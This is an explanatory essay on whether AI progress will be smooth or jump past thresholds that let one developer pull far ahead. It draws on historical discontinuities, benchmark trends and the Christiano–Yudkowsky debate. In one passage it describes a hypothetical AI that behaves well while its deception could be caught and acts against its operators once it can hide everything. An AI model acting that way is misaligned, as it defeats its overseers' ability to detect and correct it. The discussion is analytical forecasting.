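# Whether AI progress is smooth or has thresholds that let one system pull far ahead

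## What would count as smooth progress, and what as a threshold?

AI systems have improved quickly for more than a decade, but forecasters disagree about how that progress will continue. Some expect smooth progress, in which abilities keep rising without large jumps above their past trend and several developers stay close together. Others expect a threshold, where a small further gain in computing power or ability produces a much larger gain in results. The first developer to cross it might leave its rivals far behind.

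In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one system might very quickly improve itself past everything else, while Hanson expected growth to spread across many firms that trade with and copy one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the debate's vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else.

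In February 2018, Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual because a slightly weaker system nearly always comes before a strong one. The same month, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a sudden jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can reason across as many domains as a person) in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) and found none of them convincing. That August, Dafoe (2018) raised the question near the start of *AI Governance*, a research agenda on the politics of AI. He reasoned that if most of the powerful abilities arrive at the same explosive moment, there is little point in studying which will come first. They all wrote before ChatGPT and its rivals existed, so they relied heavily on analogy and theory.

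### How developers build AI models and measure them

Dafoe lists the likely inputs to AI progress as compute (the chips used to train, test and run models), talent, data, insight and money. Talented researchers supply the insights, and an insight that yields the same ability for less compute counts as algorithmic progress. Data is the text, images, code and practice problems that models learn from. Money can buy chips quickly, but hiring people takes longer, and money leads to good ideas only indirectly.

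A language model is a program with a vast number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the true next word. The loss is the average, over many words, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a good predictor of text can also be used to store it in less space.

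In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts problems, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of this learning, because it depends only on the raw model that pretraining produces.

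Developers test finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, someone writes a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable. A plot of scores on a single benchmark is therefore likely to show a flat line, a steep climb and another flat line, even if the underlying ability rose steadily.

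One remedy is a composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from nearly 40 benchmarks. Roughly, Epoch assumes that each model has a single ability, that each benchmark has a difficulty, and that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability overtakes the difficulty. It then estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two to a common scale. Epoch fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. As with IQ, ten more points do not represent a fixed amount of extra ability, so a straight line on the index is partly a product of how Epoch built it.

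### Breaks, speed and leads

Writers on this subject often treat three questions as one: whether progress breaks from its trend, how fast it goes, and whether one developer ends up far ahead. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others.

Progress can be fast and still be smooth. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes human programmers. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the results: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in under three years, spread over a long series of releases. The last step, a doubling over the previous leader, looks large, but METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours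 to 66. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

Other developers can catch up quickly after a jump. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in Epoch AI's data, where the best earlier model had scored 130. Non-reasoning models were gaining about 6 points a year, so the jump was equal to about a year of progress. The uncertainty range for o1-mini's score goes down to 133, so the true jump may have been half as big. The Chinese developer DeepSeek passed o1-mini's score in January 2025, and Anthropic did so in February.

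Describing a lead requires both the time lead, which is how many months a follower needs to match the leader's present level, and the capability lead, which is how much better the leader is today. When OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, it scored 142.7 and Google's best model scored 135.2, a capability lead of 7.5 points. At the old rate of 6 points a year, Google would have needed fifteen months to close the gap, but it had a reasoning model above o1's level in three and a half months.

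The capability lead equals the time lead multiplied by the follower's average rate of progress while it catches up. Epoch AI's figure for the frontier since reasoning models appeared is 14 points a year, and at that rate a three-month lead is 3.5 points. If everyone's progress doubles in speed and the follower is still three months behind, the gap is 7 points. Such a doubling may already have happened. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated Anthropic in late 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

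### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a jump above the past trend on some measure, and expresses its size as the number of years of earlier progress it equals. Its largest study of the subject, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, until a new invention took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The study calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the old trend was clear enough that the new point plainly lies off it.

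High-temperature superconductors are an example of a trend that both jumped and steepened. The highest temperature at which any known material would superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year when, in 1987, a new compound reached a temperature 140 years ahead of that trend. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A trend can also steepen without a jump. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024.

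When discontinuities are measured in years of progress, even a large jump in a fast-moving field can count as a small one. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, put the doubling time of task length at about 3.5 months for recent models, compared with METR's original estimate of seven. Opus 4.6 achieved a doubling in two months, which was a discontinuity of six weeks on the faster trend. A ten-year discontinuity would require 34 doublings at once, a factor of about twenty billion, taking a model from 12-hour tasks to tasks of tens of millions of years. AI Impacts chose its ten-year bar for ships, bridges and explosives. In present-day AI, a one-year jump would multiply task length about tenfold, enough to upset a forecast or a safety plan.

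### Why the choice of measure matters

The same events can look smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. OpenAI's models are a case in point. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that the company's published figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Judged by loss, OpenAI nearly stood still and then leapt. On the ECI, however, it climbed 27 points during the years of apparent standstill. (The loss figures rest on a small amount of test data, and some of the odd shape may be an artefact.)

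Kaplan makes the same argument against using loss as a safety limit. In his comparison, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. They score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them, at 0.876, but scores only 137.

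Test scores are a stand-in for things people care about more, such as economic value and military power. People disagree about whether these grow more or less smoothly than technical performance. Smooth technical progress could plausibly produce sudden results, as when boats improve little by little until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts argues that value should be smoother than technical performance, because people anticipate valuable advances and spend money to reach them early. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would then pursue that speed even if such a gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in what buyers got for their money.

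Nuclear weapons fit the reply fairly well. They were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, on evidence it calls weak. However, the reply depends on people foreseeing the threshold well in advance. It also works better for commerce than for war, because a country whose enemy has the only atomic bombs is in danger even if those bombs were expensive.

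Takeoff speed also depends on the measure chosen. Bostrom measures from AGI to superintelligence, but Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, objects in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that both endpoints are hard to define. She would rather measure how fast fields such as batteries, materials and robotics advance once AI can do all their intellectual work, counting how many years of progress at the old human pace they make in each calendar year. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He forecast that this would take about three years. People had called such views "slow takeoff", which Davidson considers a misnomer.

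### Warning and rivalry

The distinction matters largely because it affects how much warning people will get. If dangerous abilities arrive in a jump, developers and governments will face them without having dealt with weaker versions. If progress is smooth, weaker systems will come first and cause smaller problems that people can learn from. But people also need time to act on what they learn, and smooth but very fast progress might give them only a few months. Slow progress has a different risk, which is that people may get used to each change and never become alarmed.

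The distinction also matters for whether rivals can check a leader. AI Impacts thought in 2018 that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, but Cotra's account suggests that one could arise from smooth progress. Suppose AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, then takes only weeks or days to produce technology that people would have needed centuries to develop. A country with a six-month lead in AI could then have weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, and could probably impose its will on them, even if AI's own abilities had risen smoothly. On the slower view she also presents, AI cannot speed up its own progress so quickly, because machines must first automate the physical work of making chips and equipment as well. The world would still change beyond recognition within years, but a six-month lead would give a country a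 much smaller advantage.

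## How often has technology jumped ahead of its own trend?

Between about 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched history for technologies that had jumped ahead of their past trends. Its search provides a base rate, meaning how often such jumps happen across technologies in general, which forecasters can use before considering the details of AI. If such jumps are rare, a forecaster should want a good reason before predicting one in AI.

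### How AI Impacts chose and measured its cases

The researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and offered between $50 and $500 for a strong case, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. About ninety suggestions came in. For each one they took up, they looked for a measure that the invention should have improved, then for historical data on it. They set many suggestions aside for lack of data, and ignored measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

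*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how AI Impacts extrapolated trends. At each new record, a researcher judged whether progress so far looked more linear or exponential, then used the average rate up to the previous record to convert the new record into years of progress. The researcher subtracted the years that had actually passed, so a technology that stood still for a century and then made up the lost ground all at once did not count as a jump. AI Impacts started a new trend only after two surprisingly fast steps in a row.

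Deciding whether a large jump (one of more than 100 years) was also robust took judgment, as AI Impacts' records of Atlantic crossings show. Columbus's second voyage comes out 1,465 years ahead of trend because he sailed much faster than on his first. But on the first voyage he didn't know where he would land, and one earlier crossing is hardly enough data to establish a trend.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, from the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

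### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years across 20 of the 38 trends. Only 14 of them were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can appear in several trends.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
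| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
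| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. Some of the trends run for thousands of years, so the average chance of such a jump was only about 0.1% per trend per year. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend because each was so big.

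Of these figures, the yearly rate implies a 1% chance that AI will make a large jump in the next ten years. The other implies a 14% chance that AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability at research, during a large jump. The second forecast seems closer to what people disagree about. It also doesn't rely on a rate per year, which matters because AI makes far more progress in a year than bridges or ships did.

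Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) explains that she had read too much into the difficulty of finding good examples. Her change of mind slightly weakens the 2018 review of arguments about AGI, in which AI Impacts described the base rate of large jumps as "extremely low" when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years.

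### Aeroplanes and missiles: thresholds in the measure

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular crossing, and over about eighty years they raised the record in small steps to around 26 knots. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots. If the old trend had continued, ships would have reached that speed in about 2270.

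Aeroplanes themselves had not suddenly improved. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes gained both speed and range, but none of the extra speed counted towards the Atlantic record until they could fly far enough, and then all of it counted at once. The jump was so large partly because ships had been improving so slowly, by little more than a fifth of a knot a year, while the bomber was 80 knots faster than the best liner.

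Missiles had to jump for a related reason. A ballistic missile burns its engines at the start and then coasts, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the best launch angle is 45 degrees, and the range is then the square of the speed divided by the acceleration of gravity. To travel 1,600 miles, a missile needs a speed of about 5 kilometres a second when its engines stop, which gives it a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier aircraft in the data that could have carried a weapon across, a Lockheed Constellation in 1945, flew at 288 knots.

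AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* makes the same point in reverse. To be less than a century ahead of the old trend, the first intercontinental missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots, which would have limited its range to under 300 kilometres. The Soviet R-7, which first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, probably travelled at about 10,000 knots. By Grace's rough calculation, missiles like it cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

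Neither jump was inevitable. If rockets had improved no faster than aircraft, they would have crossed the ocean much later and without breaking any trend. But someone who tracked rocket speeds as well as ocean-crossing speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump years ahead. Similarly, the early sign of a jump in AI might be progress in an ability that few people were tracking.

### Nuclear weapons: a jump in power but not in cost

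The "relative effectiveness" of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemists and their predecessors raised it from about 0.5 to 2. The plutonium bomb of 1945 had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the bomb more than 3,000 years ahead of the trend, whether the trend is a straight line or an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder.

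There was no series of gradually improving nuclear bombs before 1945, whereas aeroplanes had improved steadily before they crossed the Atlantic. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release the far greater energy inside the nucleus. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, which made a very small first bomb impractical. Timing mattered too, because according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists mostly thought nuclear bombs impossible a few years before the first ones were built. The United States started work almost as soon as it realised they were feasible, and spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that people discovered the bomb only after it was already worth building.

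In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project is spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946. The same explosive energy cost about $10,500 as TNT and $5,600 as ammonium nitrate. This comparison is rough and probably understates the cost of the older explosives, since their prices are from around 1920 and cover only the raw material. It also leaves out the cost of carrying a bomb to its target, where low weight helps most. Even so, the gain of more than 2,000-fold in power per weight did not bring a comparable saving. The big saving seems to have come later, as American plans from 2013 imply a cost of very roughly $400 per ton.

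### What tends to jump, and what happens next

Power per weight is a single feature of a weapon, and features jump more often than broader measures of performance or value. In Grace's count, the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value had none, but data on those were the hardest to find, so she may have missed some.

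It's easier to reach an extreme on one feature if the builder gives up others. The first transatlantic telegraph delivered short messages more than a week faster than ships, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but the shell was small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. All three were far ahead of trend on one feature, but none advanced communication, shipping or war by a comparable amount. An AI model could similarly leap ahead on one benchmark and be unremarkable at everything else.

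Jumps also tend to coincide with a change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Aircraft speed records rose by 16 miles an hour a year until the Fairey Delta 2 broke the record in 1956, and by 129 a year afterwards. The brightest artificial light grew about half a percent brighter each year before the 1940s, then an average of 90% brighter each year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. Grace warns that this was a quick look at the data, but if the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to prepare for faster progress afterwards.

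The pyramids are a partial exception. Egyptian builders went from a height of 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Progress can also accelerate without a clear jump, as land speed records did when jet-powered cars appeared.

### The computer chess record

The strength of the best chess program is the longer of the two AI trends in the study. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the top Elo rating rose in roughly a straight line between 1984 and 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tested programs against each other on standard hardware. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a player rated 300 points higher is expected to score about 85%.

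Computer chess had one jump of four years ahead of its trend. In 2008 the top rating rose from 2935 to 3238, a gain of 303 points when the average had been about 57 a year. Part of the gain was artificial, because the association moved some programs to a faster computer when it added a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3. Other rating lists, which did not change their hardware, suggest that the faster computer accounted for about 120 points, which would reduce the jump to roughly two years. The top rating then barely moved for five years, and by 2013 it was back on the old trend line or slightly below it, so the jump brought progress early but did not start a faster trend.

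### How much this says about AI

The 32% figure is probably too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts specifically looked for sudden progress. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by giving rough verdicts on 50 technologies he considered a random enough sample. He judged that about a quarter of them had plausibly seen a big jump. AI Impacts had already measured seven of that group and found jumps in only three. The researcher who made the comparison added that a broad heading like robotics covers many separate technologies, so the rate for any one of them should be substantially lower.

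The data are also poor. Two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, very possibly because nobody recorded the machines that came in between. Grace expects that further checking would change many details, but she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three. The ten events are also not very independent. Four of them concern how fast something could cross the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern*, also on the list, laid the second telegraph cable.

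The ten-year bar is a more serious problem for applying the results to AI. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition for labelling pictures, got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every other team that year and in the two years before got at least 25% wrong. The study didn't count this as a jump because AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend, and the trend was only two years old. Both of the AI trends therefore contain a jump of a few years that the study doesn't count, although in present-day AI even a one-year jump matters. The historical record is fairly good evidence against expecting a century of progress overnight, but it provides very little evidence about jumps of one to five years.

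### New kinds of thing with no earlier trend

All of these figures exclude the sudden change that occurs when something is first invented. The first roller coaster took the number of roller coasters from zero to one, which the usual calculation counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excluded such cases as common but uninteresting. The "starting high" argument is that AGI could be an interesting case. Some features of a new invention are large from the beginning. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a much smaller one first. If AGI is a new kind of thing, it might start at a high level on something very important, and there would be no earlier trend to give warning.

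AI Impacts replies that anything important enough to worry about would also show up on some broader measure that people were already improving by other means. For example, if AGI suddenly gained an ability that could transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would also jump, and such jumps in existing measures are rare. Humans are another reason to doubt a sudden jump, because they are general intelligences well short of the best possible one, which shows that weaker versions can exist and function.

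The reply is sound, but it doesn't rule out AGI starting far ahead of trend. Transatlantic flights and nuclear explosions had no earlier trends of their own. Each could be compared with older technologies on a broader measure, as the reply would lead us to expect, but on that measure each was hundreds or thousands of years ahead of trend. The reply implies that the ordinary base rate applies to AGI, but it relies on broad measures of value, where the base rate is weakest because AI Impacts had only three of them. AI Impacts said it would take the argument more seriously if history showed that technologies which eventually prove valuable tend to start high, but it had not searched for that pattern. The argument was also stronger in 2018, when no existing machine seemed closely related to AGI. General-purpose models now have several years of records, so there will be an earlier trend to compare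 their successors with.

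## Does a slightly weaker system always come first?

Christiano (2018) makes the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. He reasons that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than how to make the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI. He adds that the slightly worse version would already transform the world, because it would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. If both claims are right, weaker systems will have already changed the world by the time the strongest one arrives, and its owner will face rivals who are nearly as well equipped.

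Hardly anyone disputes that weaker versions will exist. Most of the argument has been about whether they will be useful, since a system that falls just short and can't do anything valuable won't give people any warning or help a rival.

### A test based on world output

Christiano also proposed a test, which AI Impacts quotes. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, output should similarly double over eight years before it doubles in two. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of just under 3% a year, whereas doubling in four years requires 19% a year.

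Bostrom and Christiano mean different things by a "slow" takeoff. Bostrom's lasts decades or centuries, while Christiano's would probably fall under what Bostrom calls moderate. Christiano was also less certain of a slow takeoff than accounts of the debate sometimes suggest, and gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

The test measures speed more than smoothness. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case where AI can replace people at everything, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when humans and AI each produce one unit. A year later AI produces three units, so the total has risen from two to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from 1.01 units to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes this slightly more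 than a doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

Suppose AI output quadruples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI output is half of human output. Total output grows by about 50% in the four years before that, or roughly 70% if human output also grows at its ordinary rate. Because that is less than a doubling, this takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential throughout.

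### Would investors reach a threshold early?

Christiano's second claim fails if systems just below some threshold are worth little and systems just above it are worth a great deal. The usual answer is that investors will anticipate this jump in value. AI Impacts, for example, imagines gunmakers who would pay far more than usual to get bullets past 500 metres a second.

An invented example shows why this smooths out the benefit. Suppose the faster gun is worth 100, and making one costs 1,000 today but half as much each year. Nobody makes it until the cost falls below 100, a little over three years from now, when the net gain is close to zero. The gain rises to about 50 a year later and 75 the year after that. Bullet speed jumps when the gun goes on sale, but the benefit grows gradually.

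Christiano applies similar reasoning to AI developers. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. In a long online exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that this assumes everyone knows which line of research leads to AGI and already invests in it as heavily as the profits justify (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In his view, big advances often come from odd prototypes within large fields. Plenty of people were spending money on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and on military research when physicists built the first nuclear reactor, but hardly any of it went towards those designs. An AI industry could likewise spend a trillion dollars while a small team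 works on the decisive system with little of that money.

Christiano agrees that sudden gains are common where few people have looked. He thinks a jump is likely when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, as happened with the game of Go, and much less likely once an industry has invested trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total investment went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether large investors will fund the right designs before somebody develops them cheaply.

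### When 95% of the technology has little effect

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that similar technology need not produce similar results. If it did, he argued, someone with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas should have started a shop before Amazon, and that shop should now be worth about a tenth as much. A slightly cruder cryptocurrency should also have appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth of the traffic. He knew of no such shop or cryptocurrency.

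These examples are weaker than they look, and may reflect how markets share out rewards more than thresholds in technology. Customers tend to gather around one leading shop or currency, so a competitor can fail without being much worse. Amazon also took decades to reach its present size.

The nuclear pile is a better example, because its threshold comes from physics. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splittings that each one causes. If *k* is 0.999, a single splitting leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out, since 1 + *k* + *k*² + … adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 1.001, about 0.2% higher, the reaction doubles about every 700 generations and keeps growing until something stops it. As Yudkowsky says, there was an almost critical pile before the first working one at the University of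 Chicago, but it came only about an hour earlier.

The same formula also gives gradualists some support. One splitting leads to 10 in total when *k* is 0.9, to 100 when it is 0.99 and to 1,000 when it is 0.999, so anyone counting neutrons would have seen the threshold coming. Whether AI has anything like *k* depends mostly on how well AI can improve AI. Christiano says a mediocre self-improver will come before a great one, but Yudkowsky says the gap between them might be only a month or an hour.

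Another of Yudkowsky's thresholds comes from an AI's incentives. Suppose an AI has plans its operators would hate. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, they will probably catch it, so it behaves well and waits. Once it is confident of hiding everything, it can act, so a slight gain in skill completely changes its behaviour. Investors can't smooth out this threshold the way gunmakers smooth out theirs, because developers are not trying to sell an AI that deceives them.

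Regulation might also keep weaker systems from having much effect. In 2021 Yudkowsky pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. An AI that designed one in an hour would therefore save almost no time. He expected that a company with the technology to end the world could also use it to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end some years before regulators would approve the car. A hostile superintelligence wouldn't wait for approval. On this view world output stays on its usual path until the end, so Christiano's test gives no warning.

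Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, computer chips and everything that goes into a data centre. He thought some governments might block this, but probably not all of them. By the end of the conversation he had concluded that Yudkowsky did not really expect anyone to appear from nowhere with a hugely profitable model, even if someone could do so with one that ended the world. Yudkowsky's view may still be true, but this makes it hard to check in advance.

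### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence comes from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, and the two species' brains still have much the same structure. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of humans' effect on the world.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives two ways to measure how abruptly human intelligence evolved. Complex animals have been evolving for about 500 million years, and the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees split are 1.4% of that time. The same share of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year, although the summary itself calls this comparison forced. The second measure is the number of neurons, which roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase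 produced a cleverer ape, while the second eventually led to spaceships. If AI works similarly, most large increases in model size will bring ordinary improvements, but one will bring an enormous one.

Differences between people suggest the same thing, though less clearly. AI Impacts notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, and that fairly small differences in intelligence seem to accompany large differences in some abilities, such as developing new theories in physics. But if adding hardware helps so much, developers should already be doing it. By the time AI reaches any given level, they will be using enormous amounts of computing power, and there will be no easy gain left to cause a jump.

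Christiano replies differently to the evolutionary argument. He says natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and science and technology hardly helped with that. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at science, but nothing selected for those changes. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but has no sales department. When it sets one up, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because its managers had neglected something obvious for years. AI developers do care about usefulness, so they should find such improvements while their systems are still weak.

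AI Impacts agrees, and adds that humans may not be so exceptional at what evolution did select for, which was the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. It is unclear whether humans beat earlier hominids at this by more than those hominids beat the animals before them. If they didn't, an evolutionary process that selected for human-like success could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable.

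Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select humans for building reactors either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also do nuclear physics and metallurgy, with some help from culture. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so he argued that a small change to an ape's brain must be able to open up a huge range of new tasks at once, and that AI developers might stumble on an equivalent change. He conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. He also thought the AI of 2021 was already more general, in a shallow way, than an animal at a comparable stage.

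Yudkowsky's point shows that such a change exists, at least for brains. It doesn't show that people looking for useful systems would find nothing useful just before that change. The Astral Codex Ten summary similarly concludes that we shouldn't place much weight on the analogy.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to put numbers on Christiano's reply. He gave about a 50% chance that simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at building up culture, and about a 30% chance that AI researchers will keep finding and pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems. Christiano's reply seems to need both to be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is about 15%.

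Ngo had two main reasons for the low second figure. AI researchers have missed big ideas before, as when most of them turned away from neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). They also create modern systems through training rather than detailed design, so a model could pick up a powerful general ability that nobody was aiming for, much as humans did.

Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. He felt that each narrower question was less informative about the original one, and some readers thought he had chosen the wrong questions. One objected that human researchers plan ahead far better than evolution, which can't favour a trait for being useful a thousand generations later.

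### Did culture do the work?

Humans can build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees can't, but the gap in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee is perhaps smaller than this implies, because no individual human could build a reactor from scratch. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success mostly to better group intelligence, through innovations such as language, and not to vastly superior individual minds.

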